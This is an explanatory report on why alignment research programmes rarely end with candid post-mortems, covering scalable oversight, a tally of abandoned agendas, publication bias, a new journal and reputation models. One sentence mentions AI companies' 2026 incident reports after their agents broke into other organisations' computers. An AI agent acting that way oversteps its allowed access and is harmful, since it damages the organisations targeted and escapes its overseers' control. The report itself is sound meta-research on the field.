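# Why candid post-mortems of failed alignment research are rare

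## What a candid post-mortem is

In a post-mortem, the people responsible for a finished or abandoned effort explain why it fell short. Engineers write them after outages, and surgeons hold regular meetings for the same purpose. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Many programmes in the field end without reaching their aim, but few end with a post-mortem. The usual explanations are fear for reputations and jobs, dependence on a few funders, company secrecy, worry that candour would spread dangerous knowledge, and the time that writing takes. Weighing these explanations requires a definition strict enough to exclude documents that only resemble post-mortems.

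Alignment is a research problem because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train a neural network on examples and feedback, and the result may do well on every test while pursuing something its developers did not want. Alignment researchers work at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research, at the companies that build the leading models (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), at universities, and lately in government bodies. There have never been many of them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers, compared with the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021. The field has grown since then. *AI in 2025*, based on a talk from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that more than 300 people attended one alignment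 workshop. Even so, only a few people may know anything about why a given approach stalled.

A research programme, or agenda, is a line of projects that people pursue for months or years toward one stated aim. It depends on the results of many experiments together achieving that aim, so individual experiments can succeed while the programme fails. One example is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work too hard for people to check alone. Richard Ngo, in *What just happened?* (2026), recalls three proposals from around 2018. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification would build a capable system out of many parts that each imitate a person, Geoffrey Irving's debate would have AI systems argue before a human judge, and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling would use AI assistants to help people evaluate further AI systems. The engineering started with reinforcement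 learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and those experiments worked. OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. But the three men had justified RLHF as a first step, and in Ngo's judgement the next step more or less never came. Ngo is a critic of all three proposals, though he credits debate with some substantive theory.

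### Failure against a stated aim

A failed programme is one that its authors end or cut back without reaching their stated aim. Judging it by that aim means that rivals' opinions of the work don't decide whether it failed. Someone who believes that debate could never control a superintelligent system may think the work a waste, but if its authors promised a small demonstration and produced one, they did not fail. The drawback is that a programme with a vague aim, such as to "explore" something, can never count as failed.

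Some research programmes fail because the idea was wrong. Ngo broadly agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who objected that iterated amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions among the parts. If that is correct, more staff or money would not have made it work. Other programmes fail because an idea that might have worked was executed poorly. Ngo gives a small example from 2019, when he worked at DeepMind on training virtual characters to follow instructions in ordinary language. He says he was very unproductive then because he felt alienated from the work.

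A programme can also be sound and well run but too slow to matter. Alignment has a deadline that most basic science lacks, since a correct theory of how AI systems generalise does little good if it arrives after developers have deployed the systems it was meant for. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, considers a halt of more than a decade to make time for research whose steps must be done one after another. A halt that began in July 2026 would keep superintelligence from appearing before 2036.

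From outside, these failures look the same: the papers thin out and people take other jobs. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), imagines a newcomer called Alice who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors that people rely on give a false picture. Alice comes to understand how and why the problem is hard, sees that she has no traction, and moves to technical governance. Wentworth uses her to explain who stays in the field and who leaves. She is just as good an illustration of what leaves with her. Was the problem insoluble, did Alice lack some mathematics, or would three more years have done it? She may well know. The next newcomer has no way to tell. (Wentworth has a guess: physicists, he finds, tend to see footholds where others see a blank wall. That would make Alice's failure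 one of execution.)

### Five tests of candour

A candid account includes the original aim, how the outcome compared with that aim, the likely causes, what the authors changed as a result, and enough detail for others to check.

A candid post-mortem states the project's original aim, because without it readers can't see what the project failed to achieve. Taken by itself, RLHF is a success because it helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots, and only readers who know it was meant as a first step will ask about the second. Ngo proposes that people record the beliefs behind their big decisions, then either concede when events disprove those beliefs or announce that their reasons have changed. An aim recorded before the work begins is much harder to scale back afterwards.

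An account that leaves out the outcome usually lists lessons instead. "We learned a great deal about deception" could describe a project that nearly succeeded or one that achieved nothing. Anyone considering building on the work needs to know how far it got, on which systems, and by what measure.

Most of a post-mortem's value is in its explanation of what caused the failure. This is also the part most likely to be wrong, because the team is guessing about its own past, which is why the causes are called "likely". A team that gives two rival explanations and says how strongly it believes each is more candid than a team that tells one smooth story. If the causes are missing, the reader learns that one attempt failed but can't tell whether the idea was bad or the team was unlucky.

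Readers can check whether a team believes its own diagnosis by looking at what it changed afterward. If a team blames its failure on weak comparisons with simpler methods, then runs its next project with the same weak comparisons, readers may reasonably discount the diagnosis. But they can only do so if they know what the team did next.

Detail in a post-mortem lets readers dispute its claims. Christiano has written a retrospective on his RLHF work, and Ngo gives him some credit for it but finds the arguments very defensive. Christiano claims that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues, without RLHF. Ngo responds with the InstructGPT comparison, but adds that the researcher Beth Barnes thinks that result probably makes RLHF look better than it is, because the training aimed to please the raters. Readers who trust none of them can still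 follow the dispute, because Christiano's claim is specific enough to be wrong. A defensive account full of checkable claims is worth more than an apology without any, so tone is a poor guide to candour.

### What a post-mortem is not

A negative result is evidence that a method does not do what people hoped. It can be the core of a post-mortem, but it is not a post-mortem by itself. For example, a finding that a detector fails on unfamiliar data does not explain why a team worked on it for three years. Some disappointing experiments are too small or too muddled to settle anything, and these should be described as inconclusive rather than as negative results.

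In a pivot announcement, a group says what it will do next and may or may not give its reasons. MIRI was franker than most in 2020, when it admitted that its main research push had largely failed. A retraction withdraws a claim, and Ngo made a small one. He had written that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which did much to alert academics to how far AI might go. He has since retracted this in an edit, citing additional evidence, but he doesn't explain how he came to believe it. Redwood Research's correction of its own claims falls somewhere between a retraction and a post-mortem.

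Outside critics have nothing to protect. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* is an outsider's essay on about a decade of efforts to reduce the risk that AI drives humanity extinct. One reader who strongly disagreed with many parts of it still recommended it, because they couldn't easily think of a better one by an outsider. But outsiders don't know what the people involved believed when they made their decisions, or what they tried and dropped before publishing anything. An incident report reconstructs a single event in detail, including the order of steps, the safeguard that failed and the repair. AI companies wrote such reports in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. A report like this can be scrupulous and still not address whether the research meant to prevent the behaviour had failed.

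### Two accounts of a whole field

Wentworth calls his essay a postmortem in its subtitle. He had hoped that alignment would become a mature science with shared methods, and he declares that hope basically dead. He compares most researchers to people looking for their keys under the streetlight, because they choose easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He gives two explanations, which he illustrates with invented newcomers to the field. The first is selection, which removes Alice but keeps Bob, who works on debate and stays funded because he has toy results to show. The second is flinching, which affects individual researchers. Carol starts to wonder how to do without trustworthy sensors, sees no starting point within seconds, turns back to something easier and finds a justification later. Wentworth traces both problems to recruitment through effective altruism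 student clubs, which he thinks rarely yields the skill the hard problems demand, roughly that of a postdoctoral physicist.

Wentworth says very little about his own part in the failure. He takes the failure as given and refers objectors to other posts. He apologises to the researchers he is disparaging for being unfair to them, but not for any part he played in the outcome. About his own record, he mentions only that he has tried to some extent to train people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. The people who fail in the essay are the hypothetical Alice, Bob and Carol, so there is little to check. One later reviewer on the same page does say that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of the scholars at MATS, a training scheme for alignment researchers. That reviewer also repeats the researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor, partly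 because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. If so, alignment may have no special failure to explain. Another reviewer thought the flinching model insightful but doubted that a field should organise itself around one given problem. Wentworth may be right about all of it, but his essay is a critique of other people's programmes by someone who works in a neighbouring area.

Ngo is a harder case because he was an insider. He joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its technical safety team and moved to OpenAI in 2021. He argues that people working under the banner of alignment did a great deal to make AI more capable, and excused it with arguments about marginal effects, such as the claim that faster progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. He says he believed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when Altman made that argument, and that he flinched from the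 thought of no longer taking him at his word. Prestige was a large part of why he joined the company. He once voted down a post by Adam Shimi on the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes another of his posts, in which he counts his past self among those who made the "significant mistake" of pushing for engagement with the mainstream outlook in machine learning. He also says he has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry and now favours work on the theory of agents.

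These are real admissions, with names and dates, but other people made the decisions at the centre of Ngo's story. Amodei led the scaling of GPT-3; Christiano, Irving and Leike developed RLHF; and John Schulman worked on WebGPT, the browsing model that preceded ChatGPT. Ngo takes responsibility for going along. The post comes close to a candid post-mortem of his own conduct, but what it says about everyone else's is an accuser's testimony.

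Both writers also face a difficulty that frankness can't remove, which is that a field has no author and therefore no stated aim. Ngo supplies one, that alignment should advance faster than capabilities, but almost immediately concedes that it does not seem to have guided MIRI much. People also disagree about the outcome. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) suggests that models grow more aligned as they grow more capable, though not fast enough for the rising stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

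Claiming that a choice caused a failure implies that another choice would have gone better. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* contains a good objection to such claims. If winning a political fight inside an AI company takes the support of half the staff, and 5% of them share the concern, more courage would not have changed the result. A team reviewing its own programme can answer this objection far more easily, because it knows which options it had and turned down.

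### When the authors blame only events

A team can own a failure without blaming itself. Suppose six people spend three years on a lie detector for language models, aiming for an error rate below 1% on unseen models, and stop at 12%. Their report states the aim and the result, then gives three causes, none of which appears to be a mistake by the team: a company withdrew access to its model, a grant ended a year early, and two engineers left for better pay.

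This post-mortem may be accurate, since outside events do end programmes. Whether it is candid depends on when the error rate stopped falling. If the rate was still falling when the company cut access, the team has probably named the right cause, and someone with secure access should try again. If it had already been stuck at 12% for a year, the three events happened but don't explain the result. Dated measurements would show which was the case, so asking for detail exposes a self-serving account better than asking for humility. A reader should also notice if the team would do everything the same way next time.

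A post-mortem also needs to identify causes when nobody disputes that a programme stopped. The second step in scalable oversight is missing, and Ngo gives grounds for at least three explanations. The first is that the theory obscured the hard part of the problem. The second is that hardly anyone tried, since he knows of only two attempts at more principled work inside OpenAI, neither of which went far. The third is that the engineering that improved products absorbed the people who might have tried. If the first is right, a new team should not return to iterated amplification until it has a new idea. If the second is right, the question is nearly untouched and an inexpensive trial would be worth running. The third would suggest moving the same work to an institution that doesn't sell products. The choice matters in practice because Ngo expects the companies' next big bottleneck to be grading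 tasks that nobody can yet verify. Christiano, Irving and Leike are best placed to say how much each explanation matters.

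## How rare they are, and ordinary reasons for their absence

Nobody can say what share of failed alignment programmes end with a post-mortem. No one keeps a list of the programmes that stopped short of their aims, and counting the post-mortems is only a little easier. Alignment researchers write preprints and conference papers, but *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes how they also trade ideas on a curated web forum, in talks, in semi-public notes and by instant message. A team may have explained its failure thoroughly in a document that forty colleagues read, and an outsider would still conclude that it had written no post-mortem.

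### The missing denominator

The nearest thing to a register of alignment programmes is the 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which indexed those active at the time. Its compilers complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". One of them, who had entered the field five years earlier, wrote that the live agendas had changed completely since then. If that is even roughly right, many agendas ended in those five years, and post-mortems could have explained why.

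*Appendices to the live agendas*, by the same compilers, lists a "graveyard" of 17 ideas that nobody seemed to be pursuing any more. Only four appear without a question mark, a successor or some other qualification, and no entry explains why work on the idea stopped. The four include quantilizers, which choose at random among good options instead of seeking the best one, and logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI researchers published a working construction of a logical inductor in 2016, so that work may have stopped because it was finished.

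Irving's debate proposal is also listed in the graveyard, on the grounds that it now had other names. A year later the follow-up index, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), included a progress update on debate from researchers at Google DeepMind. Anyone counting failed programmes in 2023 would have had to decide whether debate had been abandoned, renamed or paused, and people who knew the field well could have disagreed.

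Neither index counts the programmes that ended, so this report adds the small tally below. It follows ten programmes listed in the 2023 index until December 2024. It excludes programmes at the largest AI companies, where secrecy might explain the lack of a post-mortem. The ten are a convenience sample, chosen because their entries made it possible to trace what happened to them.

| Programme in the 2023 index | Position by December 2024 | Account of an ending in either index |
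|---|---|---|
| "Sharp left turn" team (how an AI system's abilities might suddenly outrun its alignment) | Original three researchers already in the past tense in 2023 | Post-mortem |
| Ought (splitting hard questions into easy ones) | Most staff had moved to a new organisation, Elicit | None |
| Shard theory (treating an AI system's values as many competing influences) | Had become more of an empirical machine-learning programme | None |
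| Conjecture's cognitive emulation (AI that reasons in human-like steps) | Continuing under the heading "Cognitive Software" | Not applicable |
| Open Agency Architecture (AI that must prove its plans safe) | Part of a wider effort by several teams | Not applicable |
| Alignment Research Center (formal explanations of what networks do) | Continuing | Not applicable |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of safe agents) | Continuing | Not applicable |
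| Timaeus (how structure forms during training) | Continuing | Not applicable |
| QACI (a fully mathematical goal for an AI system) | Continuing | Not applicable |
| Boundaries (formalising the separation between an agent and its surroundings) | Continuing on half of one person's time | Not applicable |

Three of the ten had stopped pursuing their original aim in its original form, and the compilers knew of a post-mortem for one of them. That one-in-three rate is unreliable because the sample is tiny and programmes that people can still trace a year later are more likely to be survivors. For the 2024 edition, the compilers spent about an hour on each entry, used only public information and said they were not specialists in most of the material, so "none" in the last column means only that they linked to nothing.

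The tally is better evidence about how programmes end. None of the ten closed on a known date with a known result. Ought's staff moved to a new organisation, though the compilers called the details unclear. The shard theorists drifted toward experiments on steering models, which they could fairly describe as progress. Even the sharp left turn team's work may not have ended, because one member had a new grant and the compilers guessed that two people were still at work.

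### Missing negative results

Researchers can also look for negative results, which a post-mortem needs to draw on. Publication bias is the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones. If it is strong in alignment research, a team that wants to explain why its method failed will find few earlier failures to compare with its own.

Some direct evidence comes from work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into many rarely active components that a person can hope to interpret. Many researchers had worked on building better SAEs by early 2025, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) remarked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they had found "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They knew of two. In one, SAE components separated facts about geography less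 well than the model's ordinary neurons did. In the other, adjusting SAE components worked less well than simpler methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about bioweapons.

Publication bias would explain the shortage of negative results, but so would a shortage of tests. Kantamneni and colleagues also found few positive results on practical tasks. They described three, against two failures, so the record is not lopsided. They point out that most earlier work had judged SAEs by substitute measures, such as how accurately an SAE could reconstruct the activity it had taken apart. Researchers who never tried SAEs on practical tasks would have had no negative results from them to withhold. The small number of negative results is therefore good evidence that the literature was thin, but weak evidence that anyone had suppressed findings.

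Psychology has a cleaner comparison because some studies are published as registered reports. Researchers submit their question and method for review, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so a disappointing finding can't lead to rejection. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. For each paper, it recorded whether the result supported the first hypothesis. The result was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

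Suppose psychologists run 100 studies and 44 come out positive, as in the registered reports. If unpublished negative results alone explain why the published record is 96% positive, only about two of the 56 negative studies are published and the other 54 are not. Scheel and colleagues suggest that researchers also analyse their data in several ways until something looks positive, so some of the 54 would be published as false successes. Registered reports may also differ from other studies from the start, if people choose them for riskier hypotheses or for repeating doubtful findings.

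Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Among psychology papers, they found 64% positive results in those with plans registered in advance, including registered reports, and 79% in those without. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, thought there was still relatively little evidence on whether registered reports reduce bias as intended.

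How much of this applies to alignment is uncertain. Alignment has no comparable stock of registered reports, so nobody can repeat the exercise there. The incentives differ too. In *Registered Reports*, an argument for the format, psychologists complained that editors and reviewers often recommend against publishing replications and negative results, whereas an alignment researcher can post a negative result on a forum without an editor's approval. If negative results are missing from alignment, much of the selection probably happens earlier, when researchers decide what to test and what to write up.

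### Endings that nobody hides

Some programmes have aims too vague to fail. The 2023 index lists a $60,300 project by two people working on formal definitions of what it means for an AI system to empower or disempower someone. The compilers summarise its route to impact as "formalisms will be useful in the future". No result by any date could show that the project had fallen short, so the team will never reach a point when a post-mortem is due. The index also lists a $33,200 grant to Rubi Hudson. An AI system that makes predictions might learn to manipulate the world so that its predictions come true, and Hudson wanted to show that judging several predictors jointly removes the incentive. A proof or a counterexample would settle that. The first team may have had private milestones, and a vague aim is often the honest one at the start, when nobody knows what the work will find.

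Some programmes miss a clear aim without learning why. Redwood Research fell short of its target in an early project but did not conclude that the method was hopeless. Showing conclusively that a method fails can take more work than trying it. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with five rival methods on 113 datasets, all for a single kind of task, and still wrote that they could not rule out that SAEs were useful for other tasks. A team whose grant has just ended will not do that much work. It could publish what it knows and say that the cause is unclear, which would satisfy the tests of candour, but that doesn't feel like a finding to the person who would have to write it.

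Authors may also still believe in the idea, sometimes rightly. The compilers of the 2023 index found no public output that year from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, on its attempt to formalise explanations of how neural networks behave, and a reader could have concluded that the work had been dropped. In 2024 they listed several outputs from the same programme, including work on estimating the probability that a model produces a rare and harmful output. Vanessa Kosoy was pursuing the learning-theoretic agenda in 2023 and still leads it in 2026. A post-mortem of either programme in 2023 would have been premature.

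A researcher who should have stopped years ago would say the same things as one who is about to succeed. Outsiders can tell them apart only if the team set a date in advance by which it would either show progress or explain the lack of it. Registered reports similarly set the criteria for judging a study before anyone has a result to protect.

Researchers may also struggle to find a suitable place to publish a post-mortem. The organisers of the new Alignment Journal reviewed the existing venues when they set out their plans in April 2026. In their view, traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, and machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability. Workshops don't provide the formal publications that researchers need for their careers. Forum posts appear at once, but only the most popular get close expert review, and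 universities give little credit for them. The organisers were making the case for their own journal, so they had reason to be harsh. Still, their survey shows that an author can publish an account of a failed project on a forum but can't easily get credit for it, contrary to the common complaint that no venue will take one.

### What a write-up costs, and who gains

Even a willing author has to find the time. Suppose a team has hit a dead end and would need one month to write a proper post-mortem. Twenty other teams work on related problems, and each has a 10% chance of otherwise losing three months to the same dead end. The expected saving from the write-up is

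20 × 0.10 × 3 = 6 team-months.

In this example, writing the post-mortem takes the author a month and saves other researchers six, but the author gets none of that time back. Even with nothing to hide, the author won't write it unless they are generous or someone else pays for the month.

The result depends heavily on the number of teams. With the same chance of waste and the same three months lost, a write-up that only three other teams might plausibly use would save them 0.9 team-months in total, less than the month it takes to write. At least four teams are needed for a net saving. Many of the programmes in the 2023 index had one to five people and few obvious rivals. For some of those, a full post-mortem would be a poor use of scarce researcher time, which is enough to explain its absence.

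The calculation also assumes that the other teams find the account, read it and believe it. If only half of the teams heading for the dead end do, the saving falls to three team-months. A mistaken diagnosis could even do harm by scaring off the one team that would have made the idea work. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the benefits to funders, students choosing a subject and anyone who would learn more from the account than which approach to avoid.

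On these assumptions, shorter documents save much more time for each hour spent writing. If a rough note takes a week to write and saves half as much time as the full version, the field saves three team-months for a quarter of a month's work, a return of twelve to one instead of six to one. The author still gains nothing, but a week is a much smaller favour to ask than a month.

### Cheaper formats

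Conjecture, a company founded in 2022 to work on alignment, published an interim retrospective on its first eight months. An interim account takes less work than a final one because people still remember what they did and why. Teams also find it easier to be frank about mistakes they still have time to fix. In the retrospective, Conjecture argued for publishing faster because conversations with interpretability researchers had convinced it that short experiments and unpublished work contained a lot of knowledge that people should share.

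One interpretability researcher who replied to the post praised its candour and agreed with its main themes, but thought Conjecture had not yet got at the core of the alignment problem. The researcher had already set a low bar for writing up small experiments, but admitted to mostly procrastinating anyway. This is evidence against effort being the whole explanation, since a rough blog post takes perhaps a day. The researcher also suggested that Conjecture had an advantage over academics, who risk losing credit to a rival if they discuss partial results publicly.

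An interim retrospective does not commit anyone to a final one. By late 2023 Conjecture's entry in the index was about cognitive emulation, and by the end of 2024 it had a new heading and a broader plan for building AI software out of understandable parts. A series of dated retrospectives, unlike a single one, would show readers when each aim changed and what the company believed at the time. Steve Byrnes, who works alone on how the brain produces social instincts, closed 2024 with a review of his year and his plans for the next. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has posted informal progress updates. Researchers who report regularly like this also write up a bad year out of habit, without first having to decide that they have failed.

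The Alignment Journal offers a remedy for the lack of credit. In early September 2026 it was inviting submissions of selected papers, and its editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It has philanthropic funding for its first year. Its advisers include Christiano and Irving, though advisers do not normally make editorial decisions.

The editors say that negative results are in scope and that they "would like more of them". Their examples are impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results and attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". The last comes close to a post-mortem. A mathematician who spent two years trying to define corrigibility (the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI system) and can say exactly where every definition failed would now have somewhere to publish.

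Experimental programmes fit the journal less well. The editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. They will reject without review any interpretability paper that reports what its authors found inside a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A report on the imaginary team's three years of work on a lie detector, which stuck at a 12% error rate, would mostly concern particular models and measurements. The editors would probably reject it unless the team could draw a general principle from the failure. They also exclude position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, which would rule out many frank accounts of why a team chose badly. These limits are defensible for a new journal that wants a reputation for rigour, but they leave out much of what a post-mortem contains.

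The Alignment Journal does not pay for the month an author spends on a post-mortem. In their April plans, its organisers expected to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each and to spend about $3,000 per paper. Authors or their funders would still pay for the research itself, which the organisers estimated at $50,000 to $200,000 for a typical American paper, including salaries. Reviewers would also write a public abstract for each accepted paper, describing its weaknesses and who should read it. This could be very useful for a post-mortem, because readers need an independent opinion on whether the team's diagnosis is believable.

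The journal will not begin with registered reports. When a reader asked whether it would accept papers on the strength of their experimental design, one of the organisers called the idea a low priority, given what it would require, and thought foundational work less prone to publication bias than experimental psychology. In a later exchange, the organisers' side added that compulsory registration is cumbersome for exploratory research and hard for one journal to impose when authors can publish elsewhere. These points are reasonable for theorems but weaker for large experiments, where a team knows months ahead what it will measure and could register its aim and stopping date with little effort. The organiser did invite anyone who believes that alignment has a serious publication-bias problem to make the case, but that is hard to do without a count of unpublished results.

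## Reputation and hiring

A researcher who has time to write a post-mortem and a journal willing to publish it may still decide that publishing would hurt their career. This reasoning has three premises: readers can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from how projects turn out; a post-mortem reveals a failure that they wouldn't otherwise have seen; and jobs and fellowships depend on what they infer. If all three are true, staying quiet helps the researcher's career and doesn't require lying.

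The argument also assumes that readers learn nothing from silence. That is often false, and economists have worked out when.

### What readers infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately found that a seller who can prove a product's quality can't gain by hiding a poor result if buyers know that a result exists. Suppose ten researchers each finish a project that earns a different score from 1 to 10, and employers know that each researcher has a score. If nobody published, employers would assume the average of 5.5 for everyone, so the five researchers with 6 or more would do better to publish. Employers would then assume that the silent five average 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish too. The remaining three would average 2, which gives the researcher with a 3 a reason to publish, and then the researcher with a 2. Only the researcher with a 1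 has nothing to gain by publishing, and employers can infer that score from the silence.

Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 how this reasoning fails. Investors often can't tell whether a company's managers have any news. Silent managers may be hiding something bad or may know nothing yet, so investors value the company somewhere between what it would be worth in each case. Managers whose news would lower that valuation can therefore stay silent, and investors can't distinguish them from managers who have no news.

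Many alignment researchers are in the same position as Dye's managers. Employers have no list of finished programmes to consult, so when an applicant has published nothing for a year, they can't tell whether a project failed, is still running or never began.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a researcher might gain by staying silent. Suppose there are 100 strong researchers and 100 weak ones, and half of each group have not finished a project. Finished projects fail 60% of the time for strong researchers and 80% of the time for weak ones. Employers know these rates but don't know which researchers are strong.

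| Position | Strong researchers | Weak researchers | Chance of being strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing finished | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Finished, succeeded | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Finished, failed | 30 | 40 | 43% |

Researchers always publish their successes. If they all hide their failures, the silent group contains 80 strong researchers (50 with nothing finished and 30 who failed) and 90 weak ones (50 and 40). The chance that a silent researcher is strong is

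80 / (80 + 90) = 47%.

A researcher who admits a failure moves out of that group and into the bottom row of the table, where the chance is

30 / (30 + 40) = 43%.

The admission costs four percentage points. That is not much, but it could decide between two applicants who are otherwise equal.

Researchers can hide a failure by staying silent because some silent researchers simply have nothing finished to report. If people with nothing finished made up only a tenth of each group, a silent researcher would be rated 44%, about one point higher than one who admitted a failure. If they made up four-fifths, a silent researcher would be rated 49%, six points higher. If everyone had finished something, both would be rated 43%, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts.

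So far an admission has contained nothing but the fact of failure. Suppose instead that strong researchers can explain half of their failures convincingly, that weak ones can explain a fifth, and that both publish the failures they can explain. That makes 15 strong authors and 8 weak ones, so an explained failure rates

15 / (15 + 8) = 65%.

The silent group now has 65 strong researchers and 82 weak ones, so silence rates

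65 / (65 + 82) = 44%.

A failure with a convincing explanation is now rated much higher than silence and almost as high as a success. Researchers who can't convincingly explain a failure still keep quiet, because admitting it would get them a rating of only 15 / (15 + 32), or 32%.

Explaining a failure in public helps a researcher's reputation only if weak researchers are worse at explaining their failures. If they could explain more than about 42% of them convincingly, an explained failure would earn no more credit than saying nothing, and strong researchers would have no reason to publish theirs. Honest authors get credit for a good explanation only if readers have enough detail to catch a bad one.

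### What the model leaves out

The model rates everyone, but employers can fill only a limited number of places. Thirty of the 200 researchers have a success. A fellowship with thirty places or fewer would take only them, rejecting those who hid a failure along with those who admitted one. Hiding a failure helps only when there are more than thirty places but too few for everyone. Even then, researchers who explain a failure well are chosen first from the group without successes.

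The model also treats all problems as equally hard. If strong researchers chose harder problems and so failed 80% of the time, like the weak ones, a failure would be no evidence of ability either way, and admitting it wouldn't hurt a researcher's reputation. This may be fairly common in alignment, where the most important problems are often those nobody has made progress on. To allow for difficulty, an employer has to know the field rather than just count papers.

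Careers also last longer than one project, so someone who has reported a failure frankly may be believed more readily when they next claim success. An employer may also value the honesty for its own sake. On the other hand, the model leaves out the time that writing takes and the effect on co-authors, who share the exposure whether or not they agreed to it. It also assumes that researchers know the odds, when in practice they guess how others will judge them. Psychologists have some evidence on how good those guesses are.

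### Reactions to failure and admission

*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) surveyed 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists. Some imagined a finding of their own that they were proud of, and others imagined a prominent finding by someone else. In every scenario, an independent laboratory ran a large repeat of the study, failed to get the result, adjusted the methods, failed again, and then published and blogged about the failures. The original scientist responded online, either conceding the error or standing by the effect. The respondents then answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more damage.

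People who imagined the finding was their own expected average damage of 2.87, while people judging another scientist rated the damage at 2.24. Scientists therefore seem to overestimate how harshly their colleagues will judge them. People judging another scientist also rated the damage lower when the scientist admitted the error (2.09) than when the scientist did not (2.38). People who imagined the finding was their own expected admission to make almost no difference (2.85 with admission, 2.90 without).

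Respondents were judging scenarios, and they may have reported how they thought they ought to react. Part of the gap between the two groups could come from self-flattery, since one group predicted what "other scientists" would think and the other reported what they themselves would think. Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited many of their respondents through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been over-represented. They also left open whether a junior scientist in this position would struggle to get a job.

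A bigger difficulty in applying the result to post-mortems is that the failure was already public in every version of the story, so the scientist could only choose between conceding and resisting. Someone whose alignment project has quietly stalled can keep that private. The survey is good evidence that denial is a poor response to exposure, but it does not compare admission with silence.

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, came closer to that comparison. They asked 4,786 American adults to rate the ability and ethics of a researcher who had published an interesting result, and then to rate the same researcher after different later events. When another laboratory failed to repeat the result, both ratings fell, and they fell further if the researcher criticised the attempt. Both ratings rose above the starting point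 if the researcher accepted that the result might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why the two results differed.

In two of the events, the researcher repeated the study alone, failed to get the same result, and either published the failure or dismissed it. Publishing the failure raised ratings of the researcher's ability by 0.26 standard deviations and of their ethics by 0.44, while dismissing it lowered them by 0.34 and 0.29. The lowest ratings of all went to a researcher who published the original result and moved on to other questions. Many alignment programmes end in roughly this way.

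But respondents knew about the dismissed failure only because the question mentioned it. A real employer would have seen only the published success. Ebersole and colleagues surveyed 313 active psychology researchers, who gave broadly similar answers but were more forgiving of moving on. The researchers surveyed also compared a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. More of them thought the first was the better and more ethical scientist, but by wide margins they expected the second to get a job and keep it. If they were right about hiring, a researcher can be admired for a post-mortem and still lose out on a job to someone with a more exciting paper.

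Other surveys show that a failure by itself can damage a researcher's reputation. In *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022) gave people a news article saying that an attempt to repeat a psychologist's experiment had either worked or failed. Among 266 mostly working adults, a failed attempt lowered ratings of the psychologist's competence by about one standard deviation and ratings of integrity by 0.91. Among 252 students, competence ratings fell less (0.66), but integrity ratings fell just as much. Both groups also thought the research was less important and less deserving of funds when the attempt had failed.

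This result is compatible with Fetterman and Sassenberg's, because Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues compared failure with success, and their psychologist never had a chance to respond. Their respondents also were not people who hire scientists. The surveys support the first premise, that readers infer ability and even honesty from outcomes. They also suggest that a good response to failure restores much of the lost reputation. They provide much less evidence about whether someone with a hidden failure should reveal it.

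### What happens after a retraction

Citations show how scientists act after a colleague's failure, which may differ from what they say in surveys. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, studied 1,737 authors who had each had a single paper retracted. They matched these authors' earlier papers with others that had been cited in almost the same pattern until the retraction, then compared later citations.

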